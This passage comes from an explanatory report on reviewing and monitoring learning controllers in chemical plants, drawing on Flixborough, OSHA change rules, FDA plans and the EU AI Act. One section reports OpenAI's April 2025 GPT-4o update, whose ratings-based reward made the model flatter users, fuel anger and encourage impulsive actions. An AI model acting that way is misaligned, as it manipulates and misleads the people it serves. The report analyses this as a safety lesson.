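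The two-parameter reactor has a similar bound. While the catalyst is fresh, the stability margin is 3 − θ1, which cannot shrink by more than the distance the parameters move. At θ1 = 2.9 the margin is 0.1, so any move shorter than 0.1 is safe, but longer moves may be safe or unsafe. Moving 0.21 to θ1 = 3.05 and θ2 = 2.05 makes the reactor unstable, while moving 1.27 to θ1 = 2 and θ2 = 1 gives the best possible recovery. An alarm based on distance alone would therefore give a stronger warning for the improvement. If the controller is frozen and the catalyst ages, the distance stays at zero while the reactor becomes unstable.

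The choice of reference matters here too. Li and colleagues' method resets the reference after every task, so 100 small permitted changes could in principle add up to a large change. The resets did little harm in their test, where average forgetting rose only from 8.6% after 50 tasks to 9.9% after 100. But that result does not show that a plant could safely reset its reference at every retraining. Small changes could accumulate there, as they did with the MD-80's lubrication interval.

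### When the reviewers cannot keep up

Many monitors send doubtful cases to human reviewers. When a model becomes less reliable, it produces more of these cases, so reviewers are busiest when the plant most needs their attention.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model this as a queue in which an AI system handles low-risk cases itself and sends the rest to human reviewers. They prove that if cases needing review arrive faster on average than the reviewers can handle them, no rule for dividing cases between the AI and the reviewers can both meet the safety standard and stop the queue from growing without limit. The operator must then add reviewers or reduce the number of cases that need review.

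Suppose a company's engineers can review 60 proposed controller changes a day across its 20 plants. The monitors send them 40 a day in normal periods and 100 a day in periods of drift. Ten days of drift leave a backlog of 400, so a new proposal waits almost a week for review. The team then needs 20 normal days to clear the backlog. If drift occurs more than a third of the time, the average number of proposals exceeds 60 a day and the backlog never clears.

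Wang and Rachev also simulated content moderation with ten cases a minute and five reviewers. Each reviewer handles 1.2 cases a minute, so their combined capacity is 6 a minute, although the paper gives 7.5.

| Rule for sending cases to reviewers | Severe error rate | Average queue |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk threshold | 40.85% | 0.22 |
| Threshold adjusts to the queue | 4.65% | 5.78 |
| Threshold adjusts to the queue and to reliability | 2.54% | 6.14 |

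Adjusting to the queue accounts for most of the improvement. The very short queue under the fixed threshold suggests that this rule sent reviewers hardly any cases, although the paper describes it as building up massive queues. The fixed threshold may therefore have been an unusually weak baseline. The simulation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the system immediately detects any fall in its reliability. In a plant, detecting the fall would take time, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

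### The cost of looking

Monitoring takes money and effort away from production. On Camelyon17, running the full system of Lamaakal and colleagues took almost eight times the resources of using alarms alone, on a scale that includes both checking cases and responding to drift.

Measuring recovery time requires a disturbance, and a steady reactor may not have one. Continuous probing could force the plant to lower its average temperature, as with the 1 °C swings described earlier, but an occasional test sacrifices little output. If output falls by 1% for each degree of cooling, cooling the reactor by up to 1 °C for half an hour a week reduces weekly output by at most 0.003%. The test has risks, because with g at −0.9 a dip of 1 °C becomes a rise of 0.9 °C a minute later. If g has already passed −1, the test will start a growing oscillation. Even then, it is better for the oscillation to start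 at a time the engineers have chosen, with someone ready to shut the reactor down, than during an unexpected disturbance at night.

Updating the monitor can also hide drift. Suppose engineers retrain an anomaly detector every month on the same recent data as the controller. By day 150 of the creeping set point, the detector would treat about 99 °C as normal. The system of Lamaakal and colleagues could have a similar problem, because it processes both the recent data and the reference data with the current version of the model. If an update made the model less sensitive to some difference between the two, the monitor could miss that difference too. Monitoring with a frozen copy of the model would prevent this.

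A frozen monitor also goes out of date eventually. If managers approve a move from 93.8 to 95 °C for good reasons, a chart based on 93.8 °C will keep sounding alarms, and the crew will start to ignore it. Engineers then have to reset the baseline, but they can keep the original value on the same screen so that the total change stays visible.

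## How should changes to a learning controller be reviewed?

A monitor can show that a controller has changed, but someone has to decide which changes to allow. Chemical plants make such decisions through a process called management of change, in which staff review and authorise a modification before they make it. In 1974, an improvised pipe caused an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England. Mundy writes in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that few people in the industry appreciated the idea of management of change at the time.

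### The bypass at Flixborough

The works made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. One section passed cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, through six reactors at 155 °C and a pressure of 8.8 kilograms per square centimetre (kg/cm²). On 27 March 1974, staff found the fifth reactor leaking, and the next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long. Managers and engineers met that day and agreed to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and restart.

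The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the official inquiry report, describes how the meeting treated the connection as a routine plumbing job. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The sixth reactor stood lower than the fourth, so fitters welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg and bolted it between two flexible bellows. Engineers checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size could withstand the pressure, but nobody did the calculation for a bent pipe. The pressure put a thrust of about 38 tonnes on the bellows and tended to buckle the pipe at its joints.

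The bellows manufacturer's guide warned clearly against this arrangement without proper support, but nobody consulted it. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. One engineer sketched suitable supports, but nobody installed them, and the pipe rested on scaffold poles. The crew then tested the pipe for leaks at 9 kg/cm², but the plant's safety valves did not open until 11. A strength test to the British Standard would have gone above 11 and almost certainly burst the pipe before any cyclohexane was in it.

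The plant restarted on 1 April, and the bypass worked without trouble for two months. It failed on 1 June during another restart. The escaping cyclohexane exploded and killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. The explosion happened on a Saturday, and many more people would have been there on a working day.

During start-ups, at least one technician used to let the pressure rise to 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² before releasing the excess. This was harmless in the original plant, because the safety valves would have opened long before anything burst. A technician did it again on the morning of the accident. The inquiry thought the pressure had probably reached a similar level in the afternoon, but could not be sure because the explosion had destroyed the records. The bypass had lowered the plant's real pressure limit without anybody knowing, so the practice may have become dangerous.

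The inquiry found that nobody had knowingly taken a risk. People had overlooked the danger because they wanted to resume production, much as Rasmussen's model would predict. The works engineer had also left earlier that year, and none of the remaining senior staff had the mechanical training to recognise the problem. The inquiry recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant.

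An earlier, smaller change had caused the crack itself. Staff had sprayed cooling water on the reactor to dilute a small leak, and nitrate in the water had corroded the steel. Mundy thinks a formal review might have missed this. The reviewers might have needed both a chemist who knew the water contained nitrate and an engineer who knew nitrate could corrode steel.

### What the American rule requires

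OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, issued its rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in 1992. Paragraph (l) requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to a hazardous process, and to consider five matters before any change. The table applies these five matters to a new version of the reactor's controller.

| Matter in the rule | Questions about the new version |
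|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why did the engineers retrain it, on which data, and with what reward? |
| Effect on safety and health | How close to 100 °C will the reactor run, and how quickly will it recover from a disturbance? |
| Operating procedures | Do the instructions for alarms and for taking over by hand still fit? |
| Time period | When does the approval expire? |
| Authorisation | Who can approve the version, and who decides if that person has left? |

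The employer must also inform and train the affected staff before start-up, and update the plant's safety information if the change makes it out of date. That information includes the safe upper and lower temperature limits. A modification big enough to alter the safety information needs a separate safety review before the plant restarts.

The time period for a change is easy to neglect. Mundy recommends tracking the due dates of temporary changes so that equipment approved for a few weeks does not become permanent by default. An expiry date would also be useful for a learned controller, because it would force a review even if the controller seemed to be working well.

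### Can a retrained model be a replacement in kind?

OSHA does not require plants to review a "replacement in kind" as a change. It defines the term as a replacement that satisfies the design specification, such as a new pump that meets the same specification as the failed one. Plants can misjudge whether a replacement counts as a change. *Replacement in Kind* (2020), an insurer's guideline from AXA XL Risk Consulting, describes recognising a change as one of the more basic problems in managing it.

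New weights are the most obvious change to a learned controller, but others can matter as much. A shorter training window can drop the only remaining readings above 100 °C from the data, even though the code stays the same. A higher product price can also alter what the controller learns if the reward depends on that price. Raising the maximum set point that the controller may choose is also a change, even if the controller does not use the added range for months.

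The need to review sensor changes is less obvious. A new thermometer that responds faster than the old one may improve a simple temperature display, but a neural network that learned to allow for the old thermometer's delay may overcorrect.

Whether a retrained model can be a replacement in kind depends on the specification. A pump's flow, pressure and materials describe most of what matters to the process. If a controller's specification gives only its inputs, outputs and average prediction error, a version that runs the reactor at 97 °C could satisfy it. A useful specification would instead limit the controller's behaviour, such as its range of set points, its recovery time after a 1 °C deviation, and its response to a failed sensor.

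Engineers could test such a specification in a simulator. If a version passed in all 3,000 randomly chosen situations, they could be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations of the same kind. The test might take an afternoon, while collecting that many daily readings from the plant would take eight years. But the result is only as reliable as the simulator, and the random situations may not include the one that causes an accident.

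It seems sensible to treat a copy of the approved model on identical hardware as a replacement in kind, and any retrained model as a change. A plant could give a lighter review to retrained models that meet a detailed behavioural specification, but it would first have to test whether they meet it, and that testing is already a form of review.

### Five changes of 0.62 °C

Suppose the plant requires a full review only when a new version moves the set point by more than 1 °C. The original version runs the reactor at 93.8 °C, and each of five yearly retrainings raises that temperature by 0.62 °C. The temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C. As before, the calculation leaves out the alarm and the automatic shutdown.

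| Version | Set point | Change from the previous version | Change from the original | Readings above 100 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.80 °C | – | – | 0.1% |
| First retraining | 94.42 °C | 0.62 °C | 0.62 °C | 0.3% |
| Second | 95.04 °C | 0.62 °C | 1.24 °C | 0.7% |
| Third | 95.66 °C | 0.62 °C | 1.86 °C | 1.5% |
| Fourth | 96.28 °C | 0.62 °C | 2.48 °C | 3.1% |
| Fifth | 96.90 °C | 0.62 °C | 3.10 °C | 6.1% |

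None of the five versions gets a full review. Together they raise the set point by 3.1 °C and make readings above the limit about 60 times as common.

The remedy is to compare each version with both its predecessor and the original safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe. With the same 1 °C threshold, the second retraining would then need a full review before it went into service. The threshold may also be too loose, because even the first retraining nearly triples the share of readings above 100 °C. A limit in degrees does not show that increase, so a plant could instead set the threshold as a change in the share.

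Comparing each version with its predecessor is still useful. If one version runs the reactor at 94.7 °C and the next at 92.9 °C, both are within 1 °C of the original, but switching between them suddenly makes the reactor 1.8 °C cooler. In some processes a cooler reactor can be less safe, because it accumulates unreacted feed that can later react all at once. The operators will also have got used to the hotter version.

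Reviewers need to compare more than temperatures, which would not have revealed the shrinking stock in the storage tank example. The safety case therefore needs to list the conditions it depends on, and reviewers need to check each version of the controller against the whole list.

OSHA requires a team to update the hazard analysis of the whole process at least every five years so that it matches current operation. All five retrainings could happen between two of these updates. A careless team could also make the documents match by recording 96.9 °C as the normal temperature without asking how the reactor got there. The original figures have to stay on file beside the new ones, as they do on a good monitoring screen.

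### Approving a range in advance

If engineers expect to retrain a controller often, they can ask for approval of a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices that use AI. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can include a plan for later modifications in its first marketing application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

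According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For the reactor, the first part might allow monthly retraining on data of the same kind, within a stated range of set points. The second would specify the tests and the results a version must achieve. The third would cover the effects on the rest of the plant, including the storage tank and the laboratory.

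The reviewers have to judge the riskiest set point in the range, because an optimiser will probably end up there. Suppose they approved set points within 1 °C of 93.8 °C. At 94.8 °C, about 0.5% of readings would exceed 100 °C, nearly five times the accepted rate of 1 in 1,000. To keep to that rate, they would have to make 93.8 °C the top of the range.

Allowed ranges are harder to check when a controller can adjust several settings instead of one. Ten settings have 1,024 combinations of highest and lowest values alone, and the most dangerous combination may lie between those extremes. Reviewers can therefore approve narrow ranges for a few settings more easily than a general permission to learn.

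OSHA's rule has no equivalent plan for software, but it leaves employers to write their own procedures for authorising changes. A plant could arguably comply by considering the rule's five matters for the whole range beforehand. That reading of the rule isn't settled, so a cautious plant would ask its regulator first.

### European law on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets them. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

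The Act's definition, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concerns changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, gives two examples of changes that may affect compliance: a new operating system and a new software architecture. A change in the system's intended purpose also counts.

*Article 43.4*, as myctrl.tools reproduces it, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in service. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. This resembles an FDA plan. Its protection depends on how precisely the provider describes the change. A provider that declared only "yearly retraining on plant data" could argue that all five reactor versions were covered, but it could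 not argue this if it had declared a maximum set point of 93.8 °C.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) is a think-tank paper in a series that receives support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. It notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition saves them work later, so regulators have reason to examine it closely. The paper also discusses whether routine retraining could count as a substantial modification. In its example, a retailer periodically retrains recruitment software on the past twelve months of applications, and the software's performance shifts slightly between groups of candidates. As of June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on such questions.

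In another invented example from CERRE, a hospital uses AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates a patient's risk from surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the same score now means something different, so the ward system may give worse alarms even though it hasn't changed. An update within its approved range can therefore still require a review of every system that uses the updated system's output.

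Article 15 of the 2024 Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This rule would suit a lender whose records contain only the applicants it accepted. It fits the cooling-water forecast less well, because that forecast became more accurate with each retraining while it used up the spare cooling.

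The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The amending law, usually called the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*).

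The reactor's controller might not be covered even then. A system can be classed as high-risk if it is a safety component, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, narrows that term. Under its seventh recital, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only to optimise performance. The reactor's set-point controller is meant to increase output, yet it also determines how much safety margin is left. Whether it is covered may depend largely on how regulators treat components whose malfunction would endanger people, which the 2024 definition also included.

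OSHA's rule instead applies to any process that holds enough of a listed hazardous chemical. A change to such a process needs a review whether the change is made for safety or profit. This is the better test for machine-driven drift, because the optimiser in the storage tank example had no safety purpose.

### Trying a new version before relying on it

A new version of the controller can first run in shadow mode, where it receives live readings and computes its actions while the old version keeps control. Engineers can then compare the two without risk to the plant. But the new version's actions never take effect, so its mistakes cannot build up during the test as they might once it has control.

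In the two-parameter reactor, a month of shadow running in steady conditions would show perfect agreement between the best controller and one that would make the reactor oscillate. With the temperature steady at 90 °C, the best controller (θ1 = 2, θ2 = 1) computes a cooling action of −2 + 1 = −1, and the unstable one (θ1 = 3.05, θ2 = 2.05) computes −3.05 + 2.05 = −1. Engineers would also have to run the new version in a simulator, where, unlike in shadow running, its actions change the temperature.

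The six-month trial at ENEOS went further than shadow running because the plant responded to the recommendations that operators accepted. Operators could still refuse any recommendation.

A company with several plants can also release a new version in stages. Suppose a fault appears about once every 30 days at each plant that has the new version. A one-week trial at one plant has a 21% chance of revealing it, and a four-week trial has a 61% chance. Four weeks at five plants would raise the chance to 99% but expose all five to the fault.

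Trials have to run longer to detect slow effects. In the storage tank example, the stock did not become too small until the eighth month. If the company issues a new version every month, no version runs long enough to show such an effect, and the staged releases overlap. The company would have to retrain less often or keep one plant on an old version for comparison.

### When going back makes matters worse

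If a trial goes wrong, engineers can roll back to the previous version. Rollback works best soon after an update, before the plant has changed in ways that take longer to reverse, as the storage tank did.

Sometimes the old version no longer suits the plant. In the ageing catalyst example, θ1 moved from 2.9 to 2.75 over the year, and the temperature began to swing. If the engineers then restored the version they saved at the start of the year, the multiplier g with the aged catalyst would be 1.7 − 2.9 = −1.2. The swings would grow by 20% a minute instead of 5%, leaving the crew much less time to respond.

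The operators may have adapted too. After a year with a controller that handles feed changes by itself, they may not remember that the old one needed help. Restoring the old controller is therefore also a change, and the operators need to know what will be different. Engineers could test the saved version against the current state of the plant every few months to see whether it is still usable. They also need a fallback that does not depend on any learned model, such as cutting the feed and opening the cooling.

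### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One well-documented review failure involved an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

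OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this got through. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

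OpenAI tested the combined model before launching it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the good measurements and the testers' unease, and it launched the update.

The user trial was probably a weaker check than it seemed, because its measurements included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the model had just learned partly from such ratings. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well when users rate it. Similarly, a trial that judged the reactor's controller by its output would favour versions that ran hotter. At least one test has to measure something that the training did not reward.

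The trial also measured users' early reactions. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was faster than most industrial corrections, but OpenAI could not undo the advice people had already received. The company concluded that no launch should be considered "small" and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' judgement and the user trials looked good.

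This is OpenAI's own account, written within a week of the rollback, and it does not measure how much each change contributed. The update was a new fixed version rather than a model that learned continuously, and it involved no physical limit. But the account is good evidence about the review process. An experienced company tested a retrained model in several ways, received a warning from its own staff, and gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the warning.

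### How well does formal review work?

Flixborough shows what can happen without formal review, but not how often such review prevents accidents. Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed despite a formal review process. Competent people extended the lubrication interval under maintenance standards that committees had developed, but nobody had to justify the total increase.

Formal review can also fail because someone decides it does not apply, as managers did with environmental testing of the X-15-3's wingtip experiment. A company could make the same mistake by classifying its optimiser as business software.

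Mundy advises companies to count the temporary changes that are past their due dates and the permanent ones that still have unfinished work six months later. These figures can show that a review process is falling behind, but they don't measure the quality of its judgements, since a team that approved everything on time would have an excellent record. A company could test those judgements by occasionally slipping an unsafe version of the controller into the review queue, in simulation only, and checking whether the reviewers reject it.

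Mundy also wants companies to review changes in personnel, and finds that the industry still does this inconsistently. Flixborough was missing a mechanical engineer. A plant with a learned controller could have a similar gap if the only person who understood the training data left, or if the supplier stopped supporting the model.

### Can people review a controller that never stops changing?

A company with 20 plants whose controllers update every minute would produce 28,800 new versions a day, while the review team in the earlier example could handle only 60. Critics can reasonably object that management of change suits pipes and pumps, which people alter a few times a year, but would either stop continuous learning or become a formality. Mundy recognises the same tension in ordinary plants, where slow reviews can delay safety improvements and tempt people to bypass the process.

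Instead of reviewing every version, people can review the learning rule and the range within which it may move, and let a fixed program check each update against that range. The check has to limit the total movement, because with an update every minute, a limit of 0.01 °C per update would allow a rise of 14.4 °C in a day.

The program would send only doubtful updates to the review team. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, the team would get about 29 a day, roughly half of what it can handle. If the plants began to change and the program flagged 1 in 100, the team would get 288 a day and fall behind almost at once.

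Some changes also cannot wait for office hours, and many plants run through nights and weekends without full engineering support. Mundy describes a streamlined procedure for emergencies, in which a competent person on site decides and others assess the decision fully at the first opportunity. A similar procedure for a learned controller could let the shift manager lower the set point at any time but not raise it.

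Engineers could also give up continuous updating where the benefit is small. The controller could collect data every minute, but engineers would release a new version only once a month, after testing it. The plant would lose some efficiency between releases, though probably little if the controller is adapting to a slow change, such as a catalyst aging over a year. If a plant changes so fast that its controller must adapt every minute, engineers could restrict the adaptation to a few parameters whose effects they understand.

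When reviewers fall behind, the controller should by default stop learning and keep running the last approved version. But the reactor can keep changing, and in the ageing catalyst example a frozen controller eventually became unstable, so the approval for a frozen version also needs an expiry date. If nobody has reviewed the controller by then, the plant should reduce the feed and run cooler until somebody has.
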